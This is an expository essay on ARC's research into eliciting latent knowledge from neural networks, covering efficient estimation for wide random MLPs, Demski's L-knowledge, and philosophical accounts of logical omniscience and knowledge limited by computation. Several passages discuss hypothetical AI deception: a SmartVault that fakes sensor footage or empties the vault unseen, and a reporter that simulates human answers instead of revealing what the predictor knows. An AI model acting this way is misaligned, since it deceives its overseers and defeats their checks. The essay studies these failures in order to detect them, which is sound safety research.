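In a stronger version of the conjecture, a second algorithm produces the advice by monitoring the training run, using about as much computation as the training itself. ARC does not require the estimator to verify this advice, so the estimates are trustworthy only if the process that produced the advice is. Verification is difficult because training might have tried many sets of weights and kept one whose average was unusual by chance. The monitoring algorithm could record this, but there might be no short proof of it. ARC estimates that a version with verifiable advice would have to multiply the estimator's time by the number of weights, which would be impractical for a network with a billion weights.

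### The 2026 result

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that using a network's structure can be more efficient than sampling. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The task is to estimate a particular MLP's average output over inputs drawn at random from a bell curve.

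The method starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The description consists of cumulants, which begin with averages and correlations and continue with finer measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and gives a better estimate. For a network with *n* units per layer, the method matches the accuracy of sampling, up to a constant factor, in about 1/*n* of the time.

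The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a bell curve, as they are before training starts.
- The number of layers is fixed, and the layers are wide enough.
- The function applied to each unit is a polynomial.
- The required error is small, with its square shrinking at least as fast as 1/*n*² but no faster than some power of 1/*n*.
- The guarantee holds on average over the random weights, not for every network.

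The experiments used ReLU, a common function that isn't a polynomial. With 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, they were less efficient than sampling at the highest accuracy setting. These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

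The advantage was largest for rare events. With as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take, the method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. A set of 5,695 samples would usually contain no such event.

Random networks need no advice, because they have no learned structure to describe. In trained networks, particular fine departures from the bell curve can matter a lot, and the method would need advice on which ones to track. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be to update the advice after every step of training.

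### Finding the explanation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that anyone can find such explanations for trained networks. One objection is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and an explanation has to take that as given. But if the explanation could also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it would leave out the reason, which might be that the model is deceiving people.

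Matolcsi also objects that the search might explain too much. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards good explanations might look for a theory of gravity that connects them. Explaining things the model doesn't understand could take far more computation than training it did, and the search might run out of computation before it reached anything relevant to deception.

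Matolcsi also points out that people often explain events by goals. For example, shops have food because competent employees want to stock the shelves. But saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond explains the footage equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes it.

In 2026 ARC replied that it now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, such as a network playing chess against another program. Only facts about outside data count as given, and the search would favor simple ones like "Obama follows Barack" over ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to divide a limited budget among things to explain. It wants one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps with typical questions about the network, while the estimator handles unstructured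 details by computing for longer. A very specific question might need extra advice.

These replies give a clearer rule for what to explain, but they make the explanation itself more ambitious. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice. The researcher also explains why ARC wants to watch training instead of analysing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no feasible analysis would recover the structure, but someone watching training could have recorded it as it formed.

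### Averages and single cases

Even a complete success would give estimates of averages over inputs. Given a precise test for losing the diamond, developers might learn that a predictor's plans lose it once in a million cases, and could then train the system to lower that rate. They would not learn whether the plan under consideration would lose it.

Putting the plan and the footage in the context may not get around this, because the principle implies accuracy only on average over random contexts, and the SmartVault searches for unusual plans.

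Sampling is also a low standard for questions about hidden causes. The probability of theft given some footage is how often a world contains both the theft and that footage, divided by how often a world contains the footage. Almost no sampled world matches detailed footage, so sampling would nearly always estimate both frequencies as zero. An estimator that also returned zero for both would match sampling but be useless. To be useful, an estimator would have to do far better than the principle requires, and no feasible estimator could do that for footage that encodes a hard enough problem.

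ARC has a proposal for single cases, mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining averages.

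## Does a model know what only a long computation could extract from it?

A reporter has failed if it doesn't mention that someone has stolen the diamond when the predictor knows about the theft, but it isn't withholding anything if it doesn't reveal a message that the predictor cannot decrypt. To tell these cases apart, we need to decide how much computation it can take to extract a fact from a model's internal state for the model to still count as knowing that fact.

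Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, took up this question in response to ARC's report. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even if the correct translation from the predictor's terms into human ones is arbitrarily complex. Demski objected that if the translation can take any amount of computation, no feasible method can find it. Anyone who hopes to solve the problem therefore has to argue that this amount is limited. Whether it is depends on how many of the implications of the predictor's state the reporter has to translate. Demski described three possible answers to that question.

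### Three levels of knowledge

On the most demanding view, which Demski calls probabilistic knowledge, a model knows everything that anyone could infer from its activity. An observer with unlimited computing power could read the model's execution trace, the complete record of its computation, and work out how probable every fact about the world is given that record. If the model represents how a row of dominoes is set up, the observer can work out how they will fall, so the model counts as knowing this even if it never simulated the fall. It also counts as knowing the message behind any ciphertext in the trace.

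Demski thinks this goes far beyond what the predictor can realistically know. A reporter that revealed more than the predictor knows would do no harm, since the danger is that the predictor knows something people don't. But no feasible reporter could meet the standard. Friedl and colleagues set a similar standard by assuming that every agent makes optimal use of its model, an idealisation close to what logicians call logical omniscience.

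By a more modest standard, computationally accessible knowledge, a model knows a fact if a computationally close version of the model could report it. Demski's example is a book describing SuperSort, an imaginary sorting algorithm faster than any real one. Someone who owns the book and has to speed up a program can look up the algorithm and use it, so in a practical sense they know how to write SuperSort. Someone who owns an encrypted copy would have to find another way to speed up the program.

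The least demanding standard requires a reporter to reveal only what the model knows that it knows. For example, someone might believe that water consists of tiny demons, yet make the same predictions as a chemist. A slightly different version of this person could answer questions about hydrogen and oxygen correctly, so the chemistry is accessible, but the person is unaware of having it. Demski argues that deception requires this kind of awareness, because a deceiver has to know that it could tell the truth instead. Focusing on knowledge the model is aware of might limit the work of finding a reporter as well as the work of running it, but Demski has no formal definition of such knowledge. The standard also leaves out an important failure, because a human simulator could give false answers without representing that a truthful version of itself is possible.

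### L-knowledge

Demski proposes L-knowledge as a provisional definition of computationally accessible knowledge. Take a yes-or-no variable *X*, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A program reads the predictor's execution trace in some situation and outputs two bits. One bit shows whether the program can decide *X* in that situation. If it can, the other bit gives the value of *X*. The program has length *K* and running time *T*. The predictor has L-knowledge of *X* in that situation if some program of this kind can decide *X* there and satisfies

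*K* + log *T* < *L*.

For example, suppose a program has length 6 and takes 8 steps. In base 2, log 8 = 3, so the total is 6 + 3 = 9. Because the inequality is strict, this program establishes L-knowledge for every *L* above 9, but not for *L* = 9. A shorter or faster program might establish it at a lower level.

Doubling the running time adds one to the total, as does making the program one bit longer. The total therefore roughly measures how hard it would be to find the program by trying every possibility. A search that ran all programs in parallel, giving shorter ones more time, would finish a program with a total of 9 after about 2⁹ = 512 steps, and one with a total of 1,000 after about 10³⁰¹ steps.

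The program has to be right in every situation where it answers whether *X* is true. Otherwise the definition would be trivial, because one very short program always answers "yes", another always answers "no", and one of them is right in any given situation. The program also has to be allowed to decline to answer. Otherwise, a predictor would count as knowing where the diamond is only if a program could read the location from the trace in every situation, including those where the predictor has no idea.

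Memorising single cases gets around this requirement. Suppose there are about a trillion possible situations, each with a trace that starts with a different string of 40 bits. A program can store one of these strings with the correct answer for that situation, and decline to answer whenever the trace starts differently. It is never wrong, and it needs to store little more than 41 bits. Such a program exists for every situation and every variable, so above a fairly low level everything counts as known. Demski acknowledges this, and notes that the level depends on how hard the situation is to recognise.

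One possible repair is to count only programs that answer in at least one situation in a thousand. With a trillion situations, that means a billion correct answers, which a program of a million bits could not store separately. It could give them only if *X* followed some pattern in the traces. But a program could still contribute knowledge the model lacks. For example, a thermostat would L-know that Paris is the capital of France, because a program that ignores the trace and answers "yes" is always right.

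A more serious problem is that the sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time can be lower for an infeasible computation than for a feasible one. Suppose that a message uses a 128-bit key and is long enough that only the right key produces readable text. A 10,000-bit program could try every key, and at 1,024 steps per key it would take 2¹³⁸ steps, or about 10¹⁶ years at a billion billion steps per second. Its total is 10,138. A program that finds the diamond in a complicated predictor might be a million bits long and take a billion steps, for a total of about 1,000,030. Any *L* high enough to include the diamond's location would also include the encrypted message, although the encrypted book was meant to be an example of something a person does not know.

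Separate limits on a program's length and running time would solve this, and ARC's problem statement already limits running time. For example, a limit of 10¹² steps would allow the program that finds the diamond but rule out the one that tries every key.

L-knowledge also doesn't allow for uncertainty. A program that reads *X* correctly 95% of the time doesn't count unless it can pick out situations where it is always right. Demski mentions a relaxed version that would require only a certain percentage of correct answers, but doesn't develop it. Some such version is necessary if a predictor can know that a theft is probable without being sure of it.

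*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) goes to the other extreme. It counts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as having latent knowledge of a biomedical term's identifier if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. A model that gives the right identifier 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of passing. This threshold is reasonable for long codes, which a model will rarely guess by luck. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, random answers would pass almost every time.

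### Knowledge as something the model uses

ARC's informal criteria concern what the predictor does with a fact. Christiano and colleagues list several signs that together strongly suggest a model knows the answer to a question about some fact *Z*:

- *Z* is unambiguously something in the real world, and people roughly understand its observable effects.
- The model understands how people talk about *Z*, and would answer correctly in cases that people can judge if this lowered its loss.
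- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks *Z*, and the model's loss is lower because it does.
- On the input in question, the same feature gives the model a lower loss than it would have if *Z* were different.

Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose the camera has a clear view of the pedestal. A predictor that tracks the diamond might give the correct next image a probability of 0.99, while one that doesn't might give it 0.5. Their losses are about 0.014 bits and 1 bit. If the tracking causes this difference, the first predictor is using the diamond's location.

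A model might know something without meeting all of these criteria, or meet them all without knowing the answer, so Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision to human judgment. In a reply to Demski, Christiano put the main idea more simply, saying that a model knows the value of *X* when it behaves differently depending on *X* in order to get a lower loss. Christiano thought that such knowledge would also be computationally accessible, but that the model need not be aware of it.

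*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that Ward and colleagues define belief in a similar way for agents. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed the proposition to be false. Researchers can test this by changing the agent's inputs and watching what it does. If the agent would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it has the belief.

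In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could represent what a language model believes. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, this number accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the answers it was used to predict. It worked much less well for weaker models.

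Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs could change meaningfully while it was reasoning. The same weights can therefore lead to different beliefs depending on how long the model reasons, so a statement about what a model knows should specify that length of time, much as L-knowledge specifies a level. But their method can detect only beliefs that affect the model's answers or decisions, so it would miss a fact that the model represents but never acts on.

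### Three test cases

The definitions differ most clearly on an encrypted message, the contents of a room behind a screen, and a fact that follows from two stored facts. In the table, L-knowledge is assumed to have a separate limit on running time.

| Case | Probabilistic knowledge | L-knowledge | ARC's criterion of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message behind a ciphertext | known | not known | not known |
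| The diamond's location behind a screen | known as far as the trace settles it | known if a short simulation settles it | not known if the location no longer affects the footage |
| Whether the diamond is inside the vault, given its coordinates and the positions of the walls | known | known | unclear if the predictor never compares them |

The ciphertext is the easiest case. If the predictor can't decrypt the message and has no other source for it, nothing in its computation tracks the contents, so they can't lower its loss. But if the camera filmed the sender typing, the trace might contain the message in readable form, and a short program could find it there.

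The example of the thief's screen is an objection to ARC's criterion. If nothing behind the screen will affect the footage again, the predictor gets the same loss wherever the diamond is. A strict version of the criterion therefore implies that the predictor doesn't know where the diamond is, even if it represents the location perfectly.

ARC could reply that tracking the diamond lowers the loss in ordinary situations, and that the predictor might keep tracking it behind the screen because it runs the same computation everywhere. If it is enough that tracking is usually useful, the diamond's location still counts as known. But this reply fails if training has led the predictor to save computation by ignoring whatever the camera can't see.

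ARC could also reply that people don't need to know the location, only whether the ordinary explanation of the footage is true. To predict what the camera will show, the predictor has to take the screen into account, so the fact that the camera isn't showing the room does affect the loss. Reporting this would be enough for people to reject the plan. It would not be enough if a harmless screen went up often, for example during cleaning, because people would then need to know what happened behind it.

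L-knowledge handles the screen example better. A program can simulate the theft from the positions stored when the screen went up, and a billion steps of simulation add only about 30 to the total. But the predictor then counts as knowing the result of a simulation it never ran, so the problem from the domino example returns in a limited form.

The case of the two stored facts shows that ARC's criterion also needs a limit on computation. Suppose the predictor uses both the diamond's coordinates and the positions of the walls but never compares them. Whether it has a feature that tracks "the diamond is in the vault" depends on what counts as a feature. If only values that the predictor actually computes count, it has no such feature, and the reporter would not be required to make even this trivial comparison. If any function of the stored values counts, the predictor does have the feature,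 but the prime factors of a number on a screen would also count, since they are a function of that number.

A sensible version would allow functions that a short and fast program can compute. The two definitions would then complement each other, because L-knowledge limits the computation between the stored facts and the answer, while the criterion of use requires the predictor to use those facts. ARC's argument that a reporter need not become larger than its predictor relies on the criterion of use, so it would have to account for the extra computation that this version allows.

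Neither definition automatically separates what a model believes from other things it represents. The predictor might simulate a security guard to predict where the guard will walk. The simulated guard's opinion about the diamond is usually correct, and representing it lowers the loss. A reporter trained on cases where the guard is right could learn to read this opinion instead of the diamond's actual location. ARC's check on the particular input could help when a thief fools the guard, but someone would have to know the guard had been fooled to apply it.

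Christiano considers such borderline cases unimportant for now, because every known proposal for eliciting knowledge fails in some case where the model obviously knows the answer. But he says they matter for arguments that the whole problem is impossible, because those arguments often depend on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows. For example, the hardness results for inference show that no reporter could reveal everything that a predictor's state implies. Showing that a reporter must also fail on ARC's terms would require a fact that the predictor uses and that no feasible program can read.

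### Harmful use and neglect

Demski distinguishes two ways a system could do harm with knowledge that people lack. In what Demski calls malign use, the system bases a plan on this knowledge. For example, the SmartVault might launch its contents, including the diamond, into space while the sensors show nothing wrong. The building would look normal from the outside, but anyone who went in would find it empty.

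In malign negligence, a burglar tricks the sensors and takes the diamond without the system's help. The SmartVault's model represents what is happening, but the system does nothing to stop it because its reward depends only on what the sensors show. The screen objection applies directly here, since the theft affects neither the predicted footage nor the system's actions.

Blaming a system for neglect requires a standard for what it could have taken into account, and Demski suggests L-knowledge. If a short and fast program could read the theft from the trace, a computationally close version of the system would have responded to it, and developers should aim for that version. Otherwise, a version that responded would take too much computation to run or be too hard to find.

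### Does planning on a fact make it readable?

Demski is more worried about harmful use, and asks whether a reporter that revealed all L-knowledge would prevent such use. A system has planning-knowledge of *X* if its plans rely on *X* in an important way, so that it would act differently if *X* were different, presumably to achieve similar ends. Demski conjectures that planning-knowledge implies L-knowledge at some fairly low level.

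One reason to expect this is that a planner that runs in feasible time must react to *X* somewhere in its computation. If the value of *X* is stored in one place in a trace of 10¹⁵ entries, a program needs only about 50 bits to specify that place. Reading the value takes very few steps, so the level depends mostly on how hard the value is to translate.

Two kinds of case could refute the conjecture. A planner might respond to *X* through thousands of small heuristics, none of which tracks *X* alone, so combining them would take a very long program. A planner might also rely on an imperfect clue. For example, it might bribe a guard whenever the guard seems to be in debt, an impression that is right 95% of the time. Its plan then relies on the debt, but there may be no program that can read the debt from the trace without error. This second case is better read as an argument for Demski's relaxed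 version of L-knowledge.

The nearest proved results concern agents that can achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone can recover a model of the environment from such an agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button locks a door. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

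- turn left, then press the button 100 times and have the door lock at most 30 times
- turn right, then press the button 100 times and have the door lock more than 30 times.

The agent's first turn shows which outcome is more probable. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of 30. If the lock works 30% of the time, an optimal agent turns right when the number is 29 and left when it is 30, so the point where it switches direction gives us the 30%. Each goal has 201 sub-goals, and at that depth the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.046 for an optimal agent and about 0.065 for one that succeeds half as often.

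The result requires an agent that can plan several steps ahead. An agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not reveal any of these probabilities. For example, if it always chooses the more reliable of two locks, its choices show which lock is better but not how reliable either is.

This supports the idea that competent planning leaves readable evidence of what the planner relies on, but it doesn't prove Demski's conjecture. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, so there is no hidden diamond to ask about. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random, provided that these agents succeed more than half as often as the best possible one. But the method recovers the probability of each next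 state after each action, which is the easy, forward direction. Using the recovered model to work out the hidden cause of some footage could still be intractable.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt does allow hidden variables. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains it with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which works better. Suppose treatment B always cures half of patients, and treatment A cures 20% when the variable is 0. We set the variable to 1 with probability α and gradually raise α. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.5, its choices imply that A cures 80% of patients when the variable is 1. If it switches at α = 0.43, they imply about 90%.

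The method requires an agent that responds almost optimally to a family of such changes, and an observer who knows what the agent is trying to achieve. It also assumes unlimited exact queries, and it is an open problem how many experiments would be enough in practice. As Levine points out, the theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents the recovered model internally. A reporter for the SmartVault, by contrast, has to read one fact from one trace, and the SmartVault has only one goal.

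If Demski's conjecture is true, some short, fast program can compute each fact that a harmful plan relies on. A reporter that revealed everything such programs can compute would expose the trick behind the plan, but it might not reveal the fact that people asked about. The plan to launch the vault's contents into space relies on the sensors giving false readings, but the loss of the diamond could be a side effect that the system never takes into account. The guarantee would cover the question "are the sensors reliable?" more securely than "where is the diamond?". It would not cover neglect at all, because a system that ignores a burglary makes no plans that depend on it.

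The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the program. As Demski acknowledges, a translation may be easy to run but intractable to find, like the program that reads the hidden coins. So even if the conjecture is true, ARC would still have to train the right reporter.

If the conjecture is false, an honest reporter could output everything computationally accessible and still omit the fact that makes a plan dangerous. Developers would then need a way to detect such plans without extracting that fact. ARC hopes to do this by distinguishing between different reasons for the same footage.

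The plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* is to define what an explanation is, find sufficiently specific explanations of a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular output occurs because of a given explanation. ARC saw reasons to think the definition and the check were possible, but had no simple argument that finding the explanations was tractable. The plan doesn't require saying what the model knows, but it does require an equally precise account of what it means for an output to occur "because of" something.

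## What do logic and philosophy say about knowledge that is hard to compute?

Logicians noticed the gap between having information and being able to use it long before researchers tried to extract knowledge from neural networks. Their standard account of knowledge implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them. Most attempts to fix this limit what the knower can compute or what a particular question brings to mind.

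### Logical omniscience

In Jaakko Hintikka's account from the 1960s, people know a claim if it is true in every possible world that fits their information. Suppose a guard knows that a thief left by the north door or the south door, and that nobody could have used the south door. The thief left by the north door in every world that fits this information, so the guard knows that too.

This account leads to the problem of logical omniscience. A theorem of arithmetic is true in every possible world, so it is true in every world that fits the guard's information. The guard therefore knows all of arithmetic, including the prime factors of every number. If the guard has intercepted a ciphertext that only one message could have produced, the guard also knows the message.

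Theories of rational choice have the same problem. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) imagine that Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer within Watson's reach. Standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so under that theory Watson is already certain of the solution and has no reason to make the small effort of reading the note.

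Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, warns that the probabilities in such theories are theoretical quantities that nobody observes directly. We do observe people saying they don't know the 12th digit of pi, miscounting their change and making stupid moves in chess, and a better theory has to explain this behaviour.

Simply dropping the rules of probability would allow too much. As Elga and Rayo point out, it would still be irrational to think "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". Requiring people to respect only the obvious implications doesn't work either. If *A*₁ obviously implies *A*₂, *A*₂ obviously implies *A*₃, and so on up to *A*ₙ, then

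P(*A*₁) ≤ P(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ P(*A*ₙ).

Someone who respects each step must give *A*ₙ at least the probability of *A*₁, even if the chain has a thousand steps and nobody would find the overall implication obvious.

### Implicit, explicit and algorithmic knowledge

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, treats the standard account as a description of implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from what someone believes. Explicit belief obeys a weaker logic. If the beliefs are clauses (lists of alternatives joined by "or"), a new clause follows only if it contains every alternative in some clause already believed. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" yields "the diamond is in the vault or in the robber's pack". A computer can check this quickly by comparing lists, whereas checking ordinary logical consequence is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution.

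But the weaker logic leaves out some very easy conclusions. Suppose someone believes "the diamond is in the vault or in the robber's pack" and "the diamond is not in the vault". Anyone would immediately infer "the diamond is in the robber's pack", but this conclusion does not count as an explicit belief because it contains neither of the two original clauses. A reporter that revealed only explicit beliefs in this sense could leave out the theft.

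*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) defines an agent's knowledge by the algorithm the agent uses to work out what it knows. The agent's state consists of data and this algorithm, which takes a claim and the data and outputs "yes", "no" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the claim if the output is "yes". "No" means that the agent doesn't know the claim, and "?" means that the agent can't work out whether it does. The algorithm is sound if its "yes" and "no" answers are always right. If it is unsound, the definition describes belief instead of knowledge. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the framework to randomised algorithms that are sometimes wrong, and treats their answers as evidence.

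Halpern and colleagues, like Demski, need to rule out trivial programs that always give the same answer. They do this by requiring the algorithm to be part of the agent's state, whereas L-knowledge counts any short, fast program that an outsider could run.

Taken strictly, however, the requirement means that the predictor knows hardly anything. Its algorithm predicts footage and doesn't accept questions about diamonds. Adding a reporter supplies an algorithm that does, but then the knowledge belongs to the predictor and reporter together. We still can't tell from the definition whether the predictor already knew about the theft. Implicit knowledge doesn't help, because it would also include the contents of every encrypted message.

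The framework does describe ciphertexts well. If two agents receive the same encrypted message but only one has the key, both implicitly know the message's contents, but only the one with the key knows them algorithmically. Halpern and colleagues observe that the uncertainty in such cases is about an opponent's algorithm, since everyone knows what data the opponent has. Developers who wonder whether a predictor can read a ciphertext are in the same position, because they know what data went into the network but not what the network can compute from it.

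An agent can also lack algorithmic knowledge of something that is easy to compute. In another of their examples, a computer keeps sending a message until it receives an acknowledgement. A message from a third computer may already imply that the first message arrived. Checking for this might take only a microsecond, but the program doesn't do it, so the computer keeps sending.

### Knowledge that depends on the question

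Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to name the prime factors of 1591. Robert Stalnaker used this example in 1991 to ask, "Do you know what the prime factors of 1591 are or not?" (quoted in Aaronson, 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). A plain yes or no seems wrong because the answers to the two tasks have the same content. Stalnaker concluded that someone can store information in a form that makes it available for some purposes and not for others.

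Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) describes how early computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which list the same names and numbers as ordinary ones but sort them by number. A hacker with a reverse phone book can find out at once whose number is 545-3899, but might have to read hundreds of pages of an ordinary one to do so.

Their main example is a puzzle: is there an English word that ends in "mt"? Most people find it hard, although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have thought that they knew that already. Elga and Rayo conclude that people have the information all along, and that solving the puzzle makes it available for a new purpose. They represent a state of mind by an access table, which lists the information available for each task:

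| Task | Available information |
|---|---|
| Write "dreamt" in an essay | "dreamt" is a word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
| Say whether "dreamt" ends in "mt" | the same |
| Find a word that ends in "mt" | nothing relevant |

The predictor could have a similar table, in which the diamond's location is available for predicting footage but not for answering someone who asks where the diamond is. On this view, a reporter adds a row to the table that makes an answer possible, without adding any information about the vault. The reversal curse in language models fits the same pattern.

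An access table doesn't require the answer to have been stored in advance. Elga and Rayo compare this to buying books, where customers who want fast delivery don't care whether the seller keeps the book in a warehouse or prints it to order. Under this standard, a predictor that stores the diamond's coordinates and the positions of the walls can have access to the fact that the diamond is in the vault, even if it compares them only when asked.

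The tables also address the problem of the chain of obvious steps. In Elga and Rayo's theory, each row has its own coherent probabilities, and whenever a person's attention shifts, a new batch of obvious logical information becomes available. Someone working through a proof moves from row to row, so no single row has to include the whole chain.

But Elga and Rayo deliberately don't specify in their tables what makes information available or unavailable. A row marked "nothing relevant" could describe a word that takes ten seconds to remember or a ciphertext that nobody could decrypt, and someone designing a reporter needs to distinguish these cases. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts their approach with one that explains limited access by how thinkers process their representations. That kind of explanation is closer to what the designer needs.

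### Knowing how to produce an answer

Aaronson brings in the amount of computation directly, starting with what mathematicians mean by a "known" prime. In 2011 the largest known prime was

*p* = 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1,

which has nearly 13 million digits and would fill about 30,000 pages. Now let *p*′ be the first prime larger than *p*. This description also picks out exactly one number. We can prove that the number exists, and we can write a program that is certain to find it eventually. Yet nobody would accept *p*′ as a new record.

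Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast algorithm for writing out *p* but not for *p*′. Given any *k*, we can produce the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in time proportional to how many there are. To find the next prime, we could test one number after another, but nobody has proved that a prime always turns up soon enough for this to be fast. Cramér's conjecture implies that the gap after an *n*-digit prime is never more than about *n*², so proving it would make *p*′ a known prime by this standard. Whether someone knows a number can therefore depend on what they can prove about their algorithm, as well as on how fast it runs.

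This suggests treating knowledge as the ability to answer a whole family of questions in reasonable time. Knowing how to multiply doesn't imply knowing how to factor, so someone who can multiply 43 by 37 to get 1591 may be unable to find those factors given only 1591. Knowledge of this kind can be closed under rules for combining abilities without including everything. For example, someone who can compute two functions efficiently can also apply one after the other efficiently. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave a list of such rules that generates exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

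But a single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to both "is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find easy. Aaronson suggests that a person knows the answer if they have a fast method for some family of questions and recognise that this question belongs to it. For the vault, the reporter needs a method that covers a broad family of plans and some way to recognise a plan outside it, though a clever enough theft may look like part of a family that the reporter handles well.

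Aaronson doesn't think this solves the problem of logical omniscience, since it doesn't explain, for example, how someone comes to know an algorithm. But it does explain why you might not know the factors of a large number even if you reasoned perfectly, since there may be no fast way to find them.

### Waterfalls that play chess

Hilary Putnam and John Searle used a different argument to question whether a computation has any meaning of its own. If each way the water can start at the top of a waterfall leads to a different result at the bottom, we can label each starting state with a chess position and its result with a good move in that position. The waterfall then turns positions into good moves, and with other labels it would factor numbers.

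Aaronson replies that using the waterfall to play chess would require one program to turn a chess position into a starting state and another to turn the final state into a move. But whoever labels the states has to find the good moves first. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't, with similar demands on time and memory. If so, the waterfall does not play chess, because all the computation that finds the moves goes into the labeling.

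Complexity theorists exclude such empty translations by limiting the translator. They call a problem complete for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it. For the class P, a polynomial-time translator makes this trivial, because it can solve the original problem and ignore the target. Theorists therefore use weaker translators, such as programs whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A translation then shows something about the target, because they believe the translator is too weak to solve every problem in P by itself.

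An unrestricted reporter has the same freedom as the person labelling the waterfall. Suppose training includes 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the predictor is in a different internal state for each one. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label these states "yes" or "no", and one of them matches whatever people believe, including their mistakes. Logic has a more general version of this result. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The objects in that interpretation can be anything, as long as there are enough of them, so they could be a large predictor's internal variables.

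Limiting the reporter's length rules out a list of 1,000 labels, but not a short program that works out what people would say and then interprets the predictor's state so that those answers count as true. Such a reporter would be a human simulator that appears to translate the predictor's state.

Aaronson's comparison suggests testing whether a reporter with similar resources could do just as well without the predictor. A human simulator often could on questions that people can label, so good answers to those questions are weak evidence that the reporter has extracted any knowledge from the predictor. The comparison is more informative on questions that people can't answer by themselves, but people have no labels for scoring those answers.

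Developers could also keep the footage the same and replace the rest of the predictor's state with that from another run. If the reporter's answers never change, it isn't translating that state. If they do change, the reporter might still be reading the wrong thing, such as the opinion of a guard the predictor is simulating.

A reporter that does all the computation itself may still be safe. ARC's limits allow a reporter to run for about as long as the predictor, and people would be glad to learn of a theft even if the reporter had detected it alone. The waterfall argument matters when we want to claim that the predictor knew about the theft.

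### Information for observers with limited computing power

Claude Shannon's theory of information has its own version of omniscience. It measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty for an observer who can do any amount of computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a set *V* of allowed prediction rules. A rule takes an observation *X* and gives a probability for each value of an unknown *Y*. The remaining uncertainty, *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*), is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true value, using the best rule in *V*. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty:

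*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose an army sends long messages that order either an attack or a retreat, equally often, and encrypts each message with a new key. Without the message, the best rule gives each order a probability of 1/2, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.

| What the observer sees | Allowed rules | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted message | all functions | 0 bits | 1 bit |
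| Encrypted message | feasible programs | about 1 bit | about 0 bits |
| Decrypted message | feasible programs | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Decrypting the message creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory, processing an observation can never make it more informative about something else. *Mecha-nudges for Machines (2026)* uses the same measure of usable information and notes that it reduces to Shannon's when *V* contains every function.

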